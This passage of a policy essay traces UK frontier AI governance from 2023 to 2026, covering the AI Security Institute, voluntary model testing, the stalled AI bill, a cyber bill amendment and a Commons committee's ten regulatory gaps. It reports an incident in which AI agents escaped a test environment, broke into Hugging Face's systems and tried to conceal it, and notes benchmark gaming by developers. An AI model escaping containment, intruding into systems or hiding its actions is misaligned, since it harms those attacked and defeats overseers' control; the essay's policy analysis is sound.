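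There is a good case for giving at least one public body a narrow remit. Wheeler thought the summit was right to concentrate on problems that had emerged suddenly after relative neglect and needed international action. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the declaration's emphasis on the special responsibility of frontier developers, most of which are well-resourced companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, adds that frontier models posed only limited risks to security at the time, but companies were spending billions on more capable ones and nobody knew what these would be able to do. Focusing on the richest developers would also spare small firms a burden they could not easily carry.

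Events have since strengthened this case. In September 2023 Davies and Birtwistle warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would direct attention to "challenges that remain speculative". In the summer of 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. The incident was far from catastrophic, but loss of control is no longer just a theory. The agents escaped during OpenAI's internal testing, so a government test shortly before release might have come too late. Notice of training runs and compulsory incident reports, which both fit the institute's 2023 proposals, would be more useful in such a case.

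### Voluntary testing

AISI took over the work of the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government had announced the Taskforce in April 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. AISI became permanent but gained no power to compel companies to cooperate. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised it access to their most advanced models before release.

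Six months after the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide this access for their latest models. Even when companies cooperated, AISI could usually only send prompts to a model and study the answers. It could not inspect the training data, so it was hard to judge whether the model had dangerous abilities that the tests had missed.

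The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted that the tests were good enough. For *Under the radar?* (2024), it interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. Evaluators mainly used benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A developer can cheat on a benchmark by training a model on the questions. Small later changes to a model can also override its safety features, so the version that AISI tests may behave differently from the one the public uses. Laboratory tests also give limited information about a product's safety, which depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with which other tools.

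The institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in realistic settings. It also wanted Parliament to give AISI and the regulators powers to demand models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. It compared this with the regulation of medicines, which a company cannot sell without a regulator's approval, and noted that established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year.

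A power to block releases would depend heavily on the use of evaluation that the institute considered least ready. *Under the radar?* ranked three uses by how workable they were at the time: exploring risks first, investigating particular companies second and licensing models last. The institute argued that regulators able to block releases could push companies to develop better tests. That is plausible, but until the tests improved, a regulator might block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

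The Tony Blair Institute paper opposed turning AISI into a regulator at all, because companies might then stop trusting it. If the reports that AISI lacked access were correct, though, that trust had not achieved much. The paper also offered a sensible compromise, based on how health data is overseen. The National Data Guardian advises on its use, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. AISI could likewise develop the tests and leave enforcement to another body.

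### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit exclusion of bias, LBC reported.

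It is unclear how much changed in practice. Kyle insisted that AISI's work would stay the same, and Fortune (2025) quotes AISI's chair, Hogarth, as saying the focus had been on security from the start. If so, the decision removed little existing work. But at Bletchley the governments had agreed that tests should also cover significant harms to society, which left room for AISI to take up bias later. The 2025 announcement made it much less likely that AISI would do so.

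The new remit separates threats to security from unfair treatment, rather than present harms from future ones, since it covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which are happening now. Racial discrimination by recruitment software is one of the best-documented harms of AI, but it falls outside AISI's focus. AISI still works on loss of control. Kyle told the Commons that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

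The exclusion is defensible as a division of labour. Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, and few other bodies could do the specialised work of testing how useful models are to weapons makers. But the regulators need enough money to do their share. The Tony Blair Institute paper contrasts their £10 million with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. Its contributors thought a narrow law on frontier safety would be justifiable only if it came with more funding for regulators and a plan to close the other gaps. Five months before Kyle changed AISI's name, they also warned against defining its role solely in terms of national security.

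The Ada Lovelace Institute raised the question of definition again in August 2025, when it proposed five tests for the government's planned AI bill. One was who would decide what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

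## Attempts to write a frontier AI law, 2024 to 2026

Labour's planned AI bill never reached Parliament. The Conservatives had argued for something similar before Labour took office, in their February 2024 response to the white paper consultation.

### A promise from both parties

In March 2023, ministers thought it was too early for specific action on foundation models. In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations developing "highly capable general-purpose AI", roughly what the Bletchley summit had called frontier AI. Developers would be accountable for making their models safe enough, while existing regulators would continue to make rules for the use of AI in their own sectors. This brought the government much closer to Recommendation 13, in which the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for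 parliamentary time for a law on foundation models.

The department set no date, however, because it wanted to understand the risks better first. That was reasonable for a technology that changed every few months. But the government relied for much of its understanding on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which relied on the companies for access to their models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee in 2024 asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused AISI access to their models before release. Nothing suggests that a company withheld a model to delay regulation, but the arrangement would have allowed it.

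Labour went into the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require frontier developers to release their safety data (quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*). Such a law would have met much of Recommendation 16, on reporting to government. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned requirements for these developers but did not name a bill.

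The government was still planning a bill in August 2025, when the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed its five tests for one. Kyle left the technology post the following month without introducing it. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* described mounting criticism of Labour for failing to deliver. In the same week, Kyle had promoted a £2.7 million programme for regulators to try out AI in their own work, rather than to supervise anyone else's use of it.

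More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties, a small share of the two Houses, then called for tighter rules. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. Their campaign was organised by Control AI, a group opposed to superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities). According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, it urged the prime minister, Keir Starmer, among other things, to resist pressure from the White House, which had long opposed strict regulation. No frontier AI law had been passed when Starmer left office.

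### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Andy Burnham's government faced the question almost at once, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

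Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government declined to back it but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its own call for an AI Bill the following week.

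Narayan (2026) accepted in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that ministers had to examine how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond" as AI developed. He said that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. He was blunter at the Labour conference soon afterwards, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

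The copyright argument is weak. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. One that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Even if Narayan had been right about the law, his argument would have addressed only whether someone could build a dangerous model in Britain, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an American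 company's model.

Narayan put more weight on defence. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, describes him urging countries to prepare for attacks. Better defences help wherever a model comes from, which is an advantage over a law aimed at developers. But they do not give the government the information developers have about their models, and some of the harms AISI studies, such as help with biological weapons, are much harder to defend against than a cyber-attack.

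### The amendment to the cyber bill

On 19 October 2026 the government proposed some powers over AI developers after all, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill is mainly meant to tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

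The amendment would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier and fall within the bill, wherever the developer was based. The same could apply to a product built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Ministers could then inspect the company, test its systems, require it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused. This account comes from *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion article that calls the government's discretion very broad.

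The government's description of the purpose was more modest but compatible. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act and Parliament usually examines less closely than a bill. The government promised to consult industry first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's Recommendation 10 would have given civil society groups a formal part in that work too.

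Smith's complaint about the timing is also fair. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when members could make substantial changes, and she expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity for scrutiny.

The amendment is the closest equivalent to the powers over developers that the institute sought in Recommendation 7, but it covers a narrower set of harms. The bill would not cover a developer just because an employer used its model to reject job applicants, though it might cover the same model if a power company also used it. Ministers could then order tests that might reveal faults affecting job applicants too, but those tests would assess cyber security, not discrimination.

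The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that the government would pass it. The office also announced a further amendment that would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee had meanwhile opened an inquiry. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four leading developers, and then from AISI and senior officials. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the officials had admitted the government had not decided "how or when it will act".

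Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published "Guardrails for growth", which praised AISI's work but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. The committee argued that as long as companies cooperate only by choice, AISI cannot count on seeing a new model before its launch or on hearing about incidents, and nothing has to happen when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Even if every developer gave AISI full access, a company could still disagree with AISI's finding of a serious danger and release the model.

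The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute had anticipated some of them in 2023:

| Gap identified in 2026 | Closest recommendation from 2023 | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | 17: a broad definition of safety | Partial: no risk thresholds |
| 2. Legal powers to obtain access to models | 7 and 16: powers over developers, and access to their data and audits | Close |
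| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | 12 and 15: assurance, outside investigators and pilot tests | Partial: mostly voluntary |
| 4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | 16: notice of large training runs | Slight: notice but no controls |
| 5. Evidence of safety before release | 7 and 16: safety requirements before use, and results of internal audits | Partial |
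| 6. Compulsory incident reporting | 15 and 16: a repository of harms, and a legal duty to report to government | Close, though the duty did not name incidents |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | 7: common powers for regulators | Partial: no explicit power to halt |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | None | None |
| 9. Liability and redress | 2, 4 and 8: new rights, an ombudsman and clearer liability | Close |
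| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | None | None |

The institute was strongest on information and on what should happen after somebody suffers harm, and weakest on what developers do internally. It had concentrated on the supply chain between the developer and the public, which doesn't cover well a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it. The lack of whistleblower protection is more surprising, because the institute complained at length about how little outsiders knew, and employees are often the first to know about problems.

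Irreversible release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once other people have downloaded them, the developer cannot withdraw the model or reliably fix it. The institute had noted in 2023 that downloadable models were harder to control, but made no recommendation about it. The committee was particularly concerned about open-weight models from China, which are cheap and easy to adopt and could become widely embedded in the British economy.

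By 2024 the institute had filled one gap by calling for a power to block unsafe releases. In August 2025 it also asked who decides what "safe AI" means, which the committee later identified as the first gap. The committee answered that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable.

The committee's list does not mention sector regulators' budgets or funding for civil society, which were among the institute's main concerns. But it did go beyond frontier safety. The committee suggested five approaches that might all be necessary: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The digital rights framework has much in common with the institute's Recommendations 2 and 3, on new rights and a public statement of them.

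An advantage of a duty to prevent harm over a licensing system is that Parliament would not have to decide which tests a model must pass, when the available tests are not very reliable. The developer would have to find methods that work and justify them. The disadvantage is that a regulator may be able to prove a breach only after harm has occurred, which is too late for a model that anyone can already download. The committee accepted that each approach had limits on its own and asked the government, which had not yet produced a frontier AI bill, to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

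### Four guardrails and no bill

Burnham responded to the growing alarm on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and AISI could not rule out systems that improved themselves without human involvement. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

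Burnham proposed four guardrails for international agreement: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

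Byrne told Burnham that the guardrails echoed the report by Byrne's committee, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The second and third guardrails do match several of the ten gaps, but the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "principles are not laws". Burnham had more money to offer than his predecessors. The latest Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

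A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He told the BBC on 6 December that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds's main objection was that a British law might lead foreign developers to keep their newest models out of the country. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so Britain has more to lose from losing access than they do. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Smith adds that access also matters for security. In October, researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP,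 a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. A country without such tools would be slower to find and fix its own security weaknesses.

Smith supports this argument with research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. She attributes the delays to "regulatory friction".

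These figures do not show that a frontier AI law would delay or block many releases. Britain had no such law, so its 7% must have other causes, perhaps data protection rules or commercial priorities. The EU has an AI Act, and its figure is four percentage points higher. Even if the Act explained the whole difference, it would have affected about one release in 25. The EU's other strict rules for technology companies probably explain some of the difference. The figures also count delayed and withheld models together, though a fortnight's wait matters much less than never getting the model.

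Reynolds's worry still has some merit. An average is a poor guide to the most capable models, and going without even one of them could matter a great deal for cyber security. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying away. The risk depends on what the law requires. Submitting a copy of a report it already produces for another government would take a company little work, but waiting months for a British licence might lead it to launch elsewhere first.

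The government can also point to AISI's success without legal powers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which it used to look for vulnerabilities. This is a clear improvement on 2024 and suggests that companies will cooperate with a testing body they respect. But Anthropic cooperated voluntarily and could refuse next time. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

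Reynolds's other objection, about the limits of one country's reach, is partly right. Parliament cannot easily stop a training run in California or recall a Chinese model that British firms have already downloaded, but it can set conditions for selling or using a model in Britain. The government's own amendment to the cyber bill relies on this power, because it would let ministers make demands of a foreign developer whose model supports an essential British service. Having proposed that, ministers cannot credibly argue that national law is useless against foreign companies, though they can argue for using it sparingly.

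International agreement would avoid the risk of companies favouring one country over another, which is the best reason for Burnham's compact. It would also take longer than a domestic law and depend on other governments. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part. Britain could pass a domestic law without waiting for them, and could use it as a working example in the negotiations.

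The access argument applies much more strongly to some of the committee's ten gaps than to others. A power to block releases, or long compulsory tests before release, could lead a developer to avoid Britain. Protecting whistleblowers who work in Britain would hardly deter developers, and a duty to report serious incidents would hardly deter them either if it resembled duties elsewhere. Clearer liability falls in between because it would increase a developer's costs but would not delay a launch. Ministers could therefore legislate on several of the gaps and still leave compulsory testing to an international agreement.
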